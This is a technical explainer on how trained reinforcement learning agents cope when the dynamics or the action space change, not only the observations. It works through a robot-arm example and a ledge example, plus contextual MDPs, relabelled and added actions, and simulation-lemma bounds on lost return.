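# When a trained reinforcement learning agent meets new actions or new dynamics, not only new observations

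## What a trained agent learns and what can change around it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers usually train an agent in one environment, often a simulator, and use it in another, and the two never match exactly. Some mismatches affect only what the agent's sensors pick up, while others affect what its actions do or which actions it has.

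A robot arm with a camera and six motorized joints might learn to lift a mug off a brown table and set it on a shelf, earning a reward each time a mug reaches the shelf. After training, someone might repaint the table white, or swap the mug for one that looks the same but weighs three times as much. The arm might also break and be replaced by a different model with seven joints and a narrower gripper.

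On the white table, every motor command still has the effect it had in training, so the arm fails only if its software misreads the new picture. With the heavy mug, the picture looks the same, but the force that used to lift the mug briskly now barely moves it. With the new arm, the software may output six numbers when the hardware takes seven. An engineer learns very little about how the arm will handle the heavy mug by watching it work on white, green and striped tables.

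### The decision problem

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as five parts, M = (S, A, R, T, p):

- S is the set of states. A state of the arm's world includes the joint angles and speeds and the position of the mug.
- A is the action space, the set of commands the agent can issue. For the original arm, a command is six numbers, one per motor.
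- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities are the transition dynamics, or just the dynamics, and the weight of the mug enters here.
- R is the reward function, which pays out when the mug reaches the shelf.
- p is the distribution of starting states, such as where on the table the mug stands when an attempt begins.

"Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing.

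A policy, π(a | s), is the rule the agent uses to pick an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over an episode, which for the arm is one attempt at moving a mug. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

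That expected return is an average over what happens in the training environment, under the training dynamics. An arm that has only ever lifted light mugs learns motor commands that suit light mugs, and the objective doesn't reward it for being ready for anything else. The arm's behaviour is also hard to correct after training. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) distinguishes model-free methods, which look for a good policy without modelling the dynamics, from model-based methods, which learn to predict what follows an action. A model-free arm has no explicit entry for the mug's weight that an engineer could change. A model-based arm has a learned predictor, called a world model, but it was also trained on light mugs, and Jeen warns that learned simulators can be badly wrong outside their training data.

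The policy above takes the true state as its input, but a real arm never has access to that state. It receives observations instead, through an observation function, φ, that maps the state to sensor output, here a camera image. When observations leave out part of the state, the problem is modelled as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while leaving uncertain its mass, its friction and whether it is touching something. The heavy mug is an example. They add that acting can provide some of the missing information, since a small push shows how an object responds to force. To use that evidence, the policy needs some memory, for instance a recurrent network that takes in the history of observations and actions as well as the latest frame.

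A robot's embodiment is its body, sensors, motors and low-level controller (the software that turns a command such as "move the gripper two centimetres left" into motor currents). A new embodiment can alter nearly every part of the MDP at once. The replacement arm's seventh joint adds an angle to the state and a number to the action. The arm also looks different in the camera image, and it weighs and bends differently. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) treat new lighting on the same robot as an ordinary shift in the input data, whereas a new body requires further work before a shared model can run on it at all. They note that a different number of fingers can change which grasp will succeed, even when the goal is unchanged.

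### A family of environments with one set of actions

A single MDP cannot express "the same task with a heavier mug", because its transition function T assumes one particular weight. The usual fix is the contextual MDP, a family of MDPs indexed by a variable c, the context. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced it, with website visitors as the motivating example. A visitor's age, location and device affect how they respond to a page, stay the same throughout the visit, and may be unknown to the site. Hallak and colleagues found it more compact to keep one set of transition probabilities per context than to add these facts to the state, which would split the state space into disconnected parts because the facts never change during a visit.

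The version now in common use comes from Kirk and colleagues, who write it as

M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′ | c), p(c)).

S′ is the set of underlying states, O the set of possible observations and C the set of possible contexts. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context c from p(c) and then a starting state from p(s′ | c). The context stays fixed for the rest of the episode, so the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) is zero whenever c′ differs from c. The observation function, transition function, reward function and starting distribution all take c as an input, so each value of c specifies one complete environment. For the mug task, c might be a list of the table's colour, the mug's mass, the target shelf and the region of the table where mugs appear. The colour affects the observation function φ, the mass affects the transition function T, the shelf affects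 the reward function R, and the region affects the starting distribution.

Two papers can describe the same experiment in different terms. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes by the component they affect. Under its scheme, the repainted table would be a change to the starting state, because the look of the scene is part of the state and the paint is already there when the episode begins. Kirk and colleagues treat visual distractions, including changed object colours, as something applied to the observations. The difference doesn't matter for the arm, whose commands work the same on either table.

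Because c never changes mid-episode, a property counts as context only if it stays constant throughout the episode. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) gives the example of a wheeled robot carrying a load. The load's mass is context because it stays constant, while the ground's friction belongs to the hidden state because it varies as the robot drives. In the mug task, the mug's weight is context, but oil that gets onto the gripper halfway through a lift is not.

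Whether the agent observes c is a separate choice. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes a fully observable context, which would mean giving the arm the mug's weight before each attempt. Hallak and colleagues mostly studied hidden contexts. They noted that even an experienced agent loses some reward in every new episode until it has identified the context.

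Kirk and colleagues let the context determine every part of the MDP except the action space, which they assume is the same in all contexts. Hallak and colleagues made the same assumption in 2015, and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) still makes it, with one state space and one action space for every context. So no value of c turns the six-joint arm into the seven-joint one. Evidence that an agent generalizes across contexts in this standard sense does not show that it can handle a changed action space.

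The definition can be extended to let the available actions vary. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the context determines which actions are admissible in each state and at each step, always as a subset of one fixed master set. This covers a robot arm with a jammed joint, or one whose operators have ruled out fast movements, but not an arm with a new joint whose movements were never in the master set.

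The other way is to give every arm the same command format. If both arms accept "move the gripper two centimetres left", and each arm's own controller works out the joint movements, then the action space A is formally unchanged and the new body becomes a change in the dynamics T, which a context can describe. This is useful, but the arms still differ, and the difference may or may not be easier to deal with in T than in A. Domae and colleagues observe that the same commanded displacement may not produce the same physical behaviour on two robots, since a different gripper can change how the robot makes contact with an object. Gao and colleagues add that one arm may be unable to perform a motion that another can.

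### Zero-shot tests and the generalization gap

A test of generalization in a contextual MDP needs two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. In a zero-shot test, the agent trains only on the first set and is then tested on the second, with no further training and no data collected there beforehand. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with Procgen, a suite of video games that generates each level from a numerical seed. In the standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and is then scored on the full range of levels.

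Jeen explains "zero-shot" as "zero practice shots". Transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, by contrast, typically give the agent several episodes in the new environment to adjust. A zero-shot agent can still learn during the test episode, as long as the learning happens in the policy's memory and nobody updates the network's weights. For example, an arm is still working zero-shot if it pulls on the heavy mug, senses how slowly the mug rises and pulls harder on the same attempt, but not if engineers collect a day of heavy-mug data and retrain it overnight.

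Kirk and colleagues defend the restriction, though they concede that it may look artificial because anyone deploying a robot could collect some data on site. Deep reinforcement learning often needs too much data, or is too unsafe, to start from a poor policy in the field, so even an agent that will keep learning must perform acceptably when first deployed. In high-stakes settings, each policy update may also require repeating an expensive audit.

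"Zero-shot" describes how much practice the agent had, but not what changed. Jeen gives the example of a smart thermostat trained to hold a home at 22°C. Asking it for 18°C gives it a new task in the same building, while moving it to an office block and still asking for 22°C keeps the task but changes the dynamics. A report of zero-shot success could refer to either kind of change, or only to a change in observations, such as different wallpaper in front of a camera.

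The common summary number for such tests is the generalization gap, the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M_train) − R(π, M_test).

Suppose a policy gets 95 of 100 light mugs onto the shelf in training and 60 of 100 heavy ones in the test. With one point per mug, its average return falls from 0.95 to 0.60, a gap of 0.35. A policy that acts at random and never moves a mug has a return of 0 in both training and testing, so its gap is 0, and ranking by the gap alone would place it above the first policy. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies, and add that the size of the gap may mean little when rewards are not comparable between training and testing. A test set that is easier than the training set will also make the agent look better. For example, the first policy's gap might vanish if it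 were tested on even lighter mugs.

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for agents that act from camera images, trained agents in one fixed scene and tested them in altered scenes without further training. Wibowo and colleagues later re-examined the results for a simulated robot hand. One method, VRL3, succeeded in about 90% of attempts by the end of training, but in 0% after either mild or severe colour changes. Wibowo and colleagues call this "persistent poor performance rather than robustness". Someone who compared only the mild and severe conditions would see no loss and might call the method stable.

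The gap is still useful because benchmark tasks are often quite unlike the job an agent will eventually do. A buyer may reasonably prefer a policy with a slightly lower test score if its performance drops less between training and testing, because its behaviour in the field should be more predictable. Kirk and colleagues therefore use test return as the main measure and the gap as a secondary one, for breaking ties or for cases where assurance matters more than the average. For the arm, the main measure would be how many heavy mugs it put on the shelf, and the secondary one would be how far that number fell from training.

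### Where the central claim comes from

The same 2023 benchmark is the source of the claim that changed actions and dynamics are harder to handle than changed appearances. Yuan and colleagues varied colours, lighting and camera positions, as well as road layouts and robot bodies. Every algorithm they tried did badly on the new layouts and bodies. They attributed this to changes beyond the observations, writing that these categories "also bring modifications to the action space and transition probabilities".

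This reading is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate it. When Yuan and colleagues moved their agents from one simulated arm to two others, they used a controller that kept the number and meaning of the commands the same, so the action space, in the formal sense, hardly changed. The motion that a given command could produce did change, and so did the look of the arm in the camera image, as Wibowo and colleagues point out. The driving agents had trained on highways and then met tunnels, narrow roads and roundabouts in heavy rain at sunset, so both the weather and the layout differed from training. Wibowo and colleagues class the new layouts, along with the repainted table, as changes to the starting state rather than to the dynamics.

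## How each kind of change alters the decision problem

Experimenters can avoid most of the ambiguity in tests like these by writing down beforehand which part of the MDP differs from training. Which part differs also determines which fixes could work. Better perception can compensate for a changed observation function, but not, on its own, for changed dynamics or a changed action space.

### A ledge and a detour

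A robot must reach a goal on the far side of a pit. Its four commands are north, east, south and west. A narrow ledge runs four steps east to the goal, with a drop along its south side. A fenced detour, which leaves the start to the north, is safe but slow. Reaching the goal along the ledge gives a return of 8, reaching it by the detour gives 6, and a fall ends the episode with a return of −10. On each of the four ledge steps, the robot slips and falls with probability p.

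The robot survives all four steps with probability (1 − p)⁴, so the ledge has an expected return of

8(1 − p)⁴ − 10[1 − (1 − p)⁴] = 18(1 − p)⁴ − 10.

On a dry floor with p = 0.01, the ledge is worth 7.29, which is more than the detour, so training there should produce a policy that goes east. On a wet floor with p = 0.2, the robot survives only 41% of crossings and the ledge is worth −2.63. The two routes tie when (1 − p)⁴ = 16/18, or p ≈ 0.029. The trained policy contains only "go east from here", without the formula or the threshold, and that action is right only when p is below about 0.029.

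### When only the observations change

Now let someone paint the dry floor green. The robot slips as often as before and the rewards are the same, so the ledge is still worth 7.29 and the detour 6. The same holds in any MDP, because the observation function plays no part in what an action is worth. Write Q\*(s, a) for the highest expected return an agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

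Q\*(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The best action in s is the one with the largest Q\*. The formula contains the dynamics T, the rewards R and, through the maximum, the set of available actions. It does not contain φ.

A real policy picks its action from an image, though, so it must also recover the state from that image. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "block MDP" for problems where this is always possible. In a block MDP, each state can produce many images that no other state can produce. The images therefore fall into separate blocks, one per state, and a decoding function exists that maps every image to the correct state.

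*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to a family of environments that share their states, actions, dynamics and rewards and differ only in how states turn into images. Its example is a dishwashing robot in a kitchen with new wallpaper, where only the location and dirtiness of the dishes matter. If an image that stands for one state in one kitchen never stands for a different state in another, a single encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into a description of the state) can serve the whole family. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that, given such an encoder, any policy that is optimal in the training environments is trivially optimal in the test environments too. For the robot at the pit, an encoder that maps both the grey and the green picture to "start square" fixes the problem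 completely, without any change to the part of the network that picks the action.

The encoder may drop the colour of the floor, but it has to keep everything that affects later rewards, including things that don't affect the current one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart balances a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. A single image does not show velocity, so the block MDP example in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) uses a stack of camera frames as the observation.

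An agent may not have learned a suitable encoder even if one exists. Zhang and colleagues concede that the problem can become arbitrarily hard if the new images have nothing in common with the old ones. In one experiment, they used their invariance method to train a model to predict the motion of a simulated running robot against two background colours, then tested it on two others. It made smaller errors than a model trained on the same pooled data without the method. It also made smaller errors than a model trained with the method on a single background, which gave no way to tell the background from the parts of the picture that mattered. When they moved the camera instead, a policy trained to imitate an expert still made larger errors from the new angle, although its errors grew more slowly than those of the comparison methods.

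### When the dynamics change

Water on the floor changes the transition function T. As p rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the best first command changes from east to north. Even if the robot knows exactly where it is, it earns 8.63 less on average by still going east than by taking the detour north, so better sensing would not recover the loss.

If the robot can see the water or is told about it, one policy can handle both floors by going east when the floor is dry and north when it is wet. If the water is invisible, the best command for the same picture differs between dry and wet days. *Contextualize Me* (2022) shows more generally that, for two versions of an environment, either one policy is optimal in both or the best action differs in at least one state, called a conflict state. A policy that is optimal in both is guaranteed to exist only if it can take the context as an input.

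Suppose half of all days are wet and the robot can't tell which. Always taking the ledge earns 2.33 on average, always taking the detour earns 6, and choosing between them at random earns something in between. A robot that knew whether the floor was wet would earn 6.65. If only one day in ten is wet, the ledge becomes the better choice for the uninformed robot, earning 6.30 against 7.16 for the informed one. The best fixed rule is therefore wrong on some days, and which rule is best depends on how often the floor is wet, which the training set may not reflect accurately. A policy with memory can sometimes do better because a history of observations can stand in for the missing context, as *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

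*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof about how badly a policy can perform when it cannot see the context. The context in the proof is the location of a goal rather than the friction of a floor, but either way the policy must act the same in the same state, whatever the context. If moving towards one goal means moving away from another, the policy's average return can be arbitrarily poor. If the goals overlap, it can head for the shared area and lose very little. The proof shows only that both cases exist, but Beukman and colleagues expect the pattern to carry over to more complex problems, such as a legged robot that walks with and without cargo.

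### What visual invariance leaves out

Training for visual invariance usually means varying colours, textures, lighting or camera position until the policy acts the same way whenever the underlying state is the same. Suppose this works perfectly on the dry ledge, so that the encoder outputs "start square" for every floor colour and the robot always goes east. On the wet floor, the encoder still identifies the square correctly and the robot still goes east. The detour earned less reward than the ledge throughout training, whatever the colour, so varying the colour could not have taught the robot to go north.

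Invariance training can also make matters worse. Wet floors often shine. If the designer varied the gloss at random while leaving p at 0.01, the policy learned to ignore shine, the one visible sign it could have used to distinguish the two floors. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, raise a similar objection to methods that keep only what all training environments have in common. Such methods may discard information that the agent needs, and the common part can shrink as more environments are added.

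Huang and colleagues' model has separate parameters for changes in the observations, the rewards and the dynamics. They show that an optimal policy never needs the observation parameters as inputs, but does need any dynamics parameter that influences later rewards. In CartPole, the agent can ignore the lighting but may have to adapt to a heavier cart. An earlier method by Gamrian and Goldberg translates images from the new environment into the style of the old one and then runs the old policy. Huang and colleagues conclude by the same reasoning that this method is valid only if the observations alone have changed.

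### When the actions change

Some changes to the action space are easy to undo by translating the old policy's commands, and for others no translation exists.

The simplest case is a relabelling. On the dry ledge, suppose a technician crosses two wires, so that "east" now moves the robot south and "south" moves it east. The old policy issues "east", the robot drives off the edge, and the return is −10. Write g(a) for the old command whose effect the command a now has. Here g swaps east with south and leaves the other two alone. The new dynamics are

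T′(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, g(a)).

Crossing the wires changes only the transition probabilities, not the states or the list of commands, so by the definition of an MDP it is a change in the dynamics. Unlike the effect of the water, the robot can fully cancel this one. Wherever the old policy would have issued b, the robot issues the command a for which g(a) = b, and the value of the ledge returns to 7.29 without retraining.

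Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, define relabelling more generally as a one-to-one map between the states of two problems and, for each state, a one-to-one map between the available actions, such that matching state-action pairs have the same probabilities of next states and rewards. The optimal policies of the two problems then correspond one to one.

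The map between actions may differ from state to state. In the main example, a newsvendor orders papers each day based on a forecast. If the forecasts are 10, 20 and 15 and demand is always within one paper of the forecast, the vendor chooses among 9 to 11 papers on the first day, 19 to 21 on the second and 14 to 16 on the third. Measured relative to the forecast, all three sets of actions become −1, 0 and +1. The shared command format for two robot arms uses the same principle, though the match is only approximate.

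Someone who knows g can easily undo a relabelling, but an agent that doesn't know g will find it very hard to cope with. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* compares the situation to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. If half the training episodes have inverted motors, the correct push might be +1 in one half and −1 in the other. A policy that averages the two applies a force of 0, which is wrong in both halves.

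The same paper introduces the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which divides simulated environments into two groups. In "overlapping" environments, which vary physical quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength, a single policy can do well in every context without knowing which one it is in. In "non-overlapping" environments, most of which invert or swap commands, any single policy that has neither this knowledge nor memory must do clearly worse in at least one context.

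The benchmark's baselines include domain randomization, which trains one policy across randomly drawn versions of a simulator without revealing which version it is in. Its normalised score, pooled over training and test contexts, was 0.71 in the overlapping group and 0.41 in the non-overlapping group. A policy that also received the context as input scored the same in the overlapping group but much higher, 0.74, in the non-overlapping group. The groups contain different simulated robots, which makes them harder to compare, but the split also appears within one simple system. Domain randomization coped there when mass and friction varied, and failed when the mass and the sign of the command varied. The benchmark covers inverted and swapped commands, but not delayed, removed or added ones.

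Rescaling a command amounts to relabelling it, as long as the new command stays within the allowed range. If every motor now delivers half its old force, the policy can double its commands to produce the same forces. This fails for commands that were above half power, because the motors can no longer produce those forces.

A delay is different, because the command that matters has already gone out. If commands take effect one step late, the current state and the current command no longer predict the next state. The remedy on paper is to add the waiting command, b, to the state:

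T′((s′, a) | (s, b), a) = T(s′ | s, b).

This is an ordinary MDP again, but its state is larger, and the old policy has no input for b. If the goal lay around a corner at the end of the ledge, the old policy would command the turn when the robot reached the corner, and the robot would go one step too far before turning.

Removing a command shrinks the set of actions in the formula for Q\*, so the best possible return can fall but never rise. How much it falls depends on the dynamics. Without "north", the robot cannot start the detour. On the dry floor the best return stays the same, because the ledge was already the better route. On the wet floor it drops from 6 to 0, assuming that standing still earns nothing. An engineer could also describe the loss as a change in dynamics, by keeping "north" on the list and giving it no effect, but the robot still could not start the detour.

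Adding a command can raise the best possible return but cannot lower it, provided the old commands still work, because the old policy still earns what it did before. Suppose the robot gains a command that moves it one step east while it grips a handrail. The robot cannot slip this way, but it moves slowly, so the crossing returns 7. On the dry floor, the ordinary crossing is still better, returning 7.29. On the wet floor, the handrail is now the best option, ahead of the detour, but a network with four outputs cannot select the new command.

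Replacing the six-joint arm with the seven-joint arm changes the dimension of the action space, and this does not reduce to a change in dynamics. T accepts commands of six numbers and T′ accepts commands of seven, so the relabelling equation would need a one-to-one correspondence g between the two sets of commands. If the sets are finite and differ in size, no such g exists. If the commands are continuous, g exists in set theory but cannot be continuous in both directions, so it would pair some neighbouring commands on one arm with commands that are far apart on the other. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader notion of context, which can describe a robot's body and affect how its actions map to movements. This notion fits the crossed-wires case well, but the paper still lists transfer between bodies among the open challenges.

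A looser kind of map, called an MDP homomorphism, sometimes lets a policy carry over. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a map that may send several states to one and several actions to one, provided that the merged pairs have the same reward and the same probability of reaching each group of states. For example, a seven-joint arm can usually hold its gripper in one place with its elbow in many positions. If the elbow's position never matters, all the joint commands that move the gripper the same way count as one action. A policy written in terms of gripper movements then carries over, and the arm may use any of the matching joint commands. If a wall is close enough for the elbow to hit, those commands have different consequences and the map fails. The map also cannot cover movements that only the seven-joint arm can make.

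Homomorphisms also show why an encoder cannot compensate for relabelled actions. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), a homomorphism that must keep every action's label reduces to bisimulation, the notion of equivalent states behind the wallpaper example. Two states are bisimilar if each identically named command gives the same reward in both and the same probability of reaching each group of equivalent states. Joosten and Küfer point out that, under this test, a tic-tac-toe board does not match even its own rotation, because the moves have different names. By the same test, the start square with crossed wires and the start square without them are different states, even if they look identical.

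### Exceptions in both directions

An observation change can alter the best decision if it destroys information. Suppose the ledge starts to the east on half of all days and to the west on the others, with an open drop on the opposite side, while the detour always starts north. A robot with a clear view picks the right side and earns 7.29. In thick fog, it cannot tell the two layouts apart, and no encoder can recover the difference from the image. Guessing a side earns 7.29 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −1.35, so the detour is now the best choice, even though the dynamics and rewards have not changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the block MDP, noting that the environment is only partially observable once states with different values can produce the same observation.

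A change in dynamics can also leave the best action unchanged. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the ledge is worth 6.60 and is still better than the detour. A test would show a generalization gap of 0.69, but retraining could not close it because no policy does better on that floor. At p = 0.03 the detour is better, but a robot that keeps to the ledge loses only 0.06. The analysis by Huang and colleagues includes the extreme case of a dynamics parameter that has no influence on later rewards, such as the stiffness of a door the robot never uses. Many ordinary physical changes fall between these extremes. In the actuator benchmark, domain randomization was enough for a simulated walking robot whose motor strength and gravity varied, and information about the context could even hinder it.

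### Classifying a change

In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues traced each hazard facing a driverless warehouse vehicle, including malfunctions, a changed layout and noisy sensors, to one or two parts of the MDP. Their list of parts leaves out the observation function, so they assigned noisy sensors to another part. For an agent that works from camera images, the observation function needs to be listed separately. Kirk and colleagues do this in their example of a self-driving car, where weather and lighting change the observation function, road surfaces change the transitions, and new locations change the distribution of starting states.

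One event can cause several kinds of change. Rain darkens the image and also makes the road slippery, and a better encoder helps only with the darker image. So it is worth answering all of the following questions, even after finding one change. The questions apply to cases where the reward has stayed the same.

1. Does each new sensor reading still point to a single state? Look for pairs of situations that need different commands but now give the same reading. If there are none, a better encoder can repair the observation part of the change. If there are some, the agent needs another sensor, a memory or a more cautious policy.
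2. From the same state, does the same command still lead to the same next states with the same probabilities? Compare individual steps from matching states, because a lower return on its own doesn't show which part of the MDP has changed.
3. If the outcomes differ, would renaming or rescaling the commands restore the old ones? Check the strongest commands as well as the typical ones. If the translation works across the whole range, put it between the policy and the motors and leave the policy alone.
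4. Does the next state depend on commands from earlier steps? If it does, the system has a delay, and the policy needs the waiting commands as an input.
5. Are any commands missing or new? A missing command matters if the best policy for the new conditions would use it, and a new one matters if it beats the best of the old ones.
6. Has the number of joints or motors changed? If so, look for a command format that both bodies can follow, and check whether the differences it hides, such as the position of an elbow, affect the task.
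7. Which action is best under the new dynamics, especially where a mistake is expensive? At the ledge, a rough estimate of p settles this unless it falls close to 0.029.
8. Can the agent find out which version of the environment it is in before it has to commit itself? If it can't, and the versions call for different actions, someone has to decide which version the policy should get wrong.

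## How much a change in dynamics can cost

The simulation lemma limits how far the value of one policy can differ between two MDPs that have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. An engineer who knows how slippery the wet floor is can use it to calculate an upper limit on the lost reward before sending the robot across the ledge.

### The simulation lemma, one step at a time

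Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a short proof. Let V_old(s) be a policy's expected return from state s under the training dynamics T_old, and V_new(s) its expected return under the new dynamics T_new. The immediate reward is the same in both, so it cancels in the subtraction. For the action a that the policy picks, this leaves

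V_new(s) − V_old(s) = γ [Σ T_new(s′ | s, a) V_new(s′) − Σ T_old(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′)].

Adding and subtracting Σ T_new(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′) inside the brackets turns the right-hand side into

γ Σ T_new(s′ | s, a) [V_new(s′) − V_old(s′)] + γ Σ [T_new(s′ | s, a) − T_old(s′ | s, a)] V_old(s′).

The sum on the left is the original difference in value, one step later. The sum on the right is a one-step error, e(s, a): the change in next-state probabilities, weighted by what those states were worth in training. Substituting the formula into itself again and again leaves only one-step errors:

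V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = the average of γe(s₀, a₀) + γ²e(s₁, a₁) + γ³e(s₂, a₂) + …,

where the average runs over episodes under the new dynamics. So far everything is exact.

The total variation distance, δ, is half the sum of |T_new(s′ | s, a) − T_old(s′ | s, a)| over all next states s′. It is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. At worst, all of that probability moves from the most valuable next state to the least valuable, so the error at each step is at most δ times the spread of later values. Over n steps without discounting, the value can change by at most n × δ × spread.

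With discounting and rewards between 0 and R_max, later values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), and the weights γ + γ² + … add up to γ/(1 − γ). The limit becomes

|V_new − V_old| ≤ γδR_max / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) counts the steps on which an error can occur, and the other measures how much future reward each error can affect. At γ = 0.99, their product is 10,000.

### The ledge in numbers

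The four-step ledge has no discount (γ = 1). Water raises the chance of a slip from 0.01 to 0.2 per step, a total variation distance of 0.19. Later values range from −10 for a fall to 8 at the goal, a spread of 18. The bound on the drop in expected return is therefore 4 × 0.19 × 18 = 13.7. The actual drop is 9.9, from 7.29 to −2.63.

The exact formula explains the other 3.8. It weights each of the four one-step errors by the chance that the robot is still on the ledge, which gives 3.32, 2.68, 2.17 and 1.75, or 9.92 in total. The bound uses 3.42 for all four, mostly because it ignores that a robot that has fallen cannot fall again.

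In lecture slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson writes the exact formula with the roles swapped, taking the visits from one MDP and the later values from the other. Either pairing works, so an engineer can take the visit frequencies from training logs, as long as the spread covers every value possible under the new dynamics.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also gives a version that compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. On the ledge, the trajectory distributions for the two floors are 0.551 apart, which is the difference in the chance of getting across. Multiplying 0.551 by 18 gives exactly the true drop. Computing this version requires the probability of every complete crossing. On a harder task, finding those probabilities usually means running the policy, either in simulation or in the real environment.

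### Long tasks

If the ledge is forty steps long and the rewards stay the same, the bound becomes 40 × 0.19 × 18 = 137. This is useless, because no change can reduce the return by more than 18, the difference between always arriving and always falling. With δ = 0.19, the bound passes 18 at the sixth step. A policy that still tries to cross loses 12.0, as its expected return drops from 2.0 to almost −10.

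*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the problem to how the standard proof adds up errors. The proof lets the new dynamics misplace another 19% of the probability at every step, so the total exceeds 100% after six steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states. At least (1 − δ)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. On the four-step ledge, this gives a bound of 18 × (1 − 0.81⁴) = 10.3, close to the true 9.9. On the forty-step ledge, it gives just under 18, which is correct but no more helpful.

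For discounted tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct two MDPs that differ by exactly this much. In one, the agent earns 1 on every step forever. In the other, it has a chance δ on each step of dropping into a state that pays nothing and has no way out, much like the pit. At γ = 0.99, where no policy can earn more than 100, the two bounds compare as follows:

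| Change per step, δ | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The standard bound is close to the best possible when the change in dynamics, δ, is very small, but it gives no useful limit on the loss once δ exceeds about 1%. Even the tight bound allows a 1% change to halve an agent's return.

### The cost of keeping the old policy

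Retraining cannot always recover a drop in return, as the floor with a 2% slip rate showed. Lobel and Parr split the amount it can recover, which is the cost of keeping the old policy, into three differences:

1. the new best policy's value under the new dynamics, minus its value under the old ones;
2. the new best policy's value under the old dynamics, minus the old policy's value there;
3. the old policy's value under the old dynamics, minus its value under the new ones.

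The middle difference is never positive, because the old policy was optimal in training. The simulation lemma bounds each of the other two, so the loss from keeping the old policy is at most twice that bound.

On the ledge, twice the bound is 27.4, again more than the robot could lose. Knowing which routes the water affects gives a better figure. The detour is dry and worth 6 on either day, so the three differences are 0, −1.29 and 9.92, which add up to the 8.63 that the robot loses by still going east. An engineer who had only the lemma's bound of 13.7 for the third difference would get a ceiling of 12.4 on the loss.

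### Drift into unfamiliar states

Changed dynamics also change which states the agent visits. Suppose a safety rope now catches the robot when it slips and leaves it tilted over the pit, with its camera pointing down. Slips occur in 3.9% of crossings on the dry floor and 59% on the wet floor, so a view that was rare in training is now common. The observation function is unchanged, since the same position still produces the same image. But the encoder may encode this view poorly, and the policy has had little training in getting the robot upright again.

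*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses an agent that acts almost optimally after any history of observations and actions it met in training, and arbitrarily after any other. The paper's upper bound on the agent's loss depends mainly on how often the agent ends up in histories it never met. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows the agent to lose its entire return if it spends just 1% of its discounted time in such histories. The analysis is theoretical and varies where episodes start while keeping the dynamics fixed. A change in dynamics, such as a wet floor, can also lead the agent into new histories more often, and it can make some of the agent's learned actions wrong in familiar states.

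Drift can lead people to underestimate the bound given by the simulation lemma. The lemma still holds, but the spread must include the values of states that training never reached. Twenty crossings of the dry ledge produce no falls about 45% of the time. An engineer who saw no falls and took the spread only from the visited squares, which were worth between 7.29 and 8, would calculate a supposed bound of 0.5 when the true drop is 9.9.

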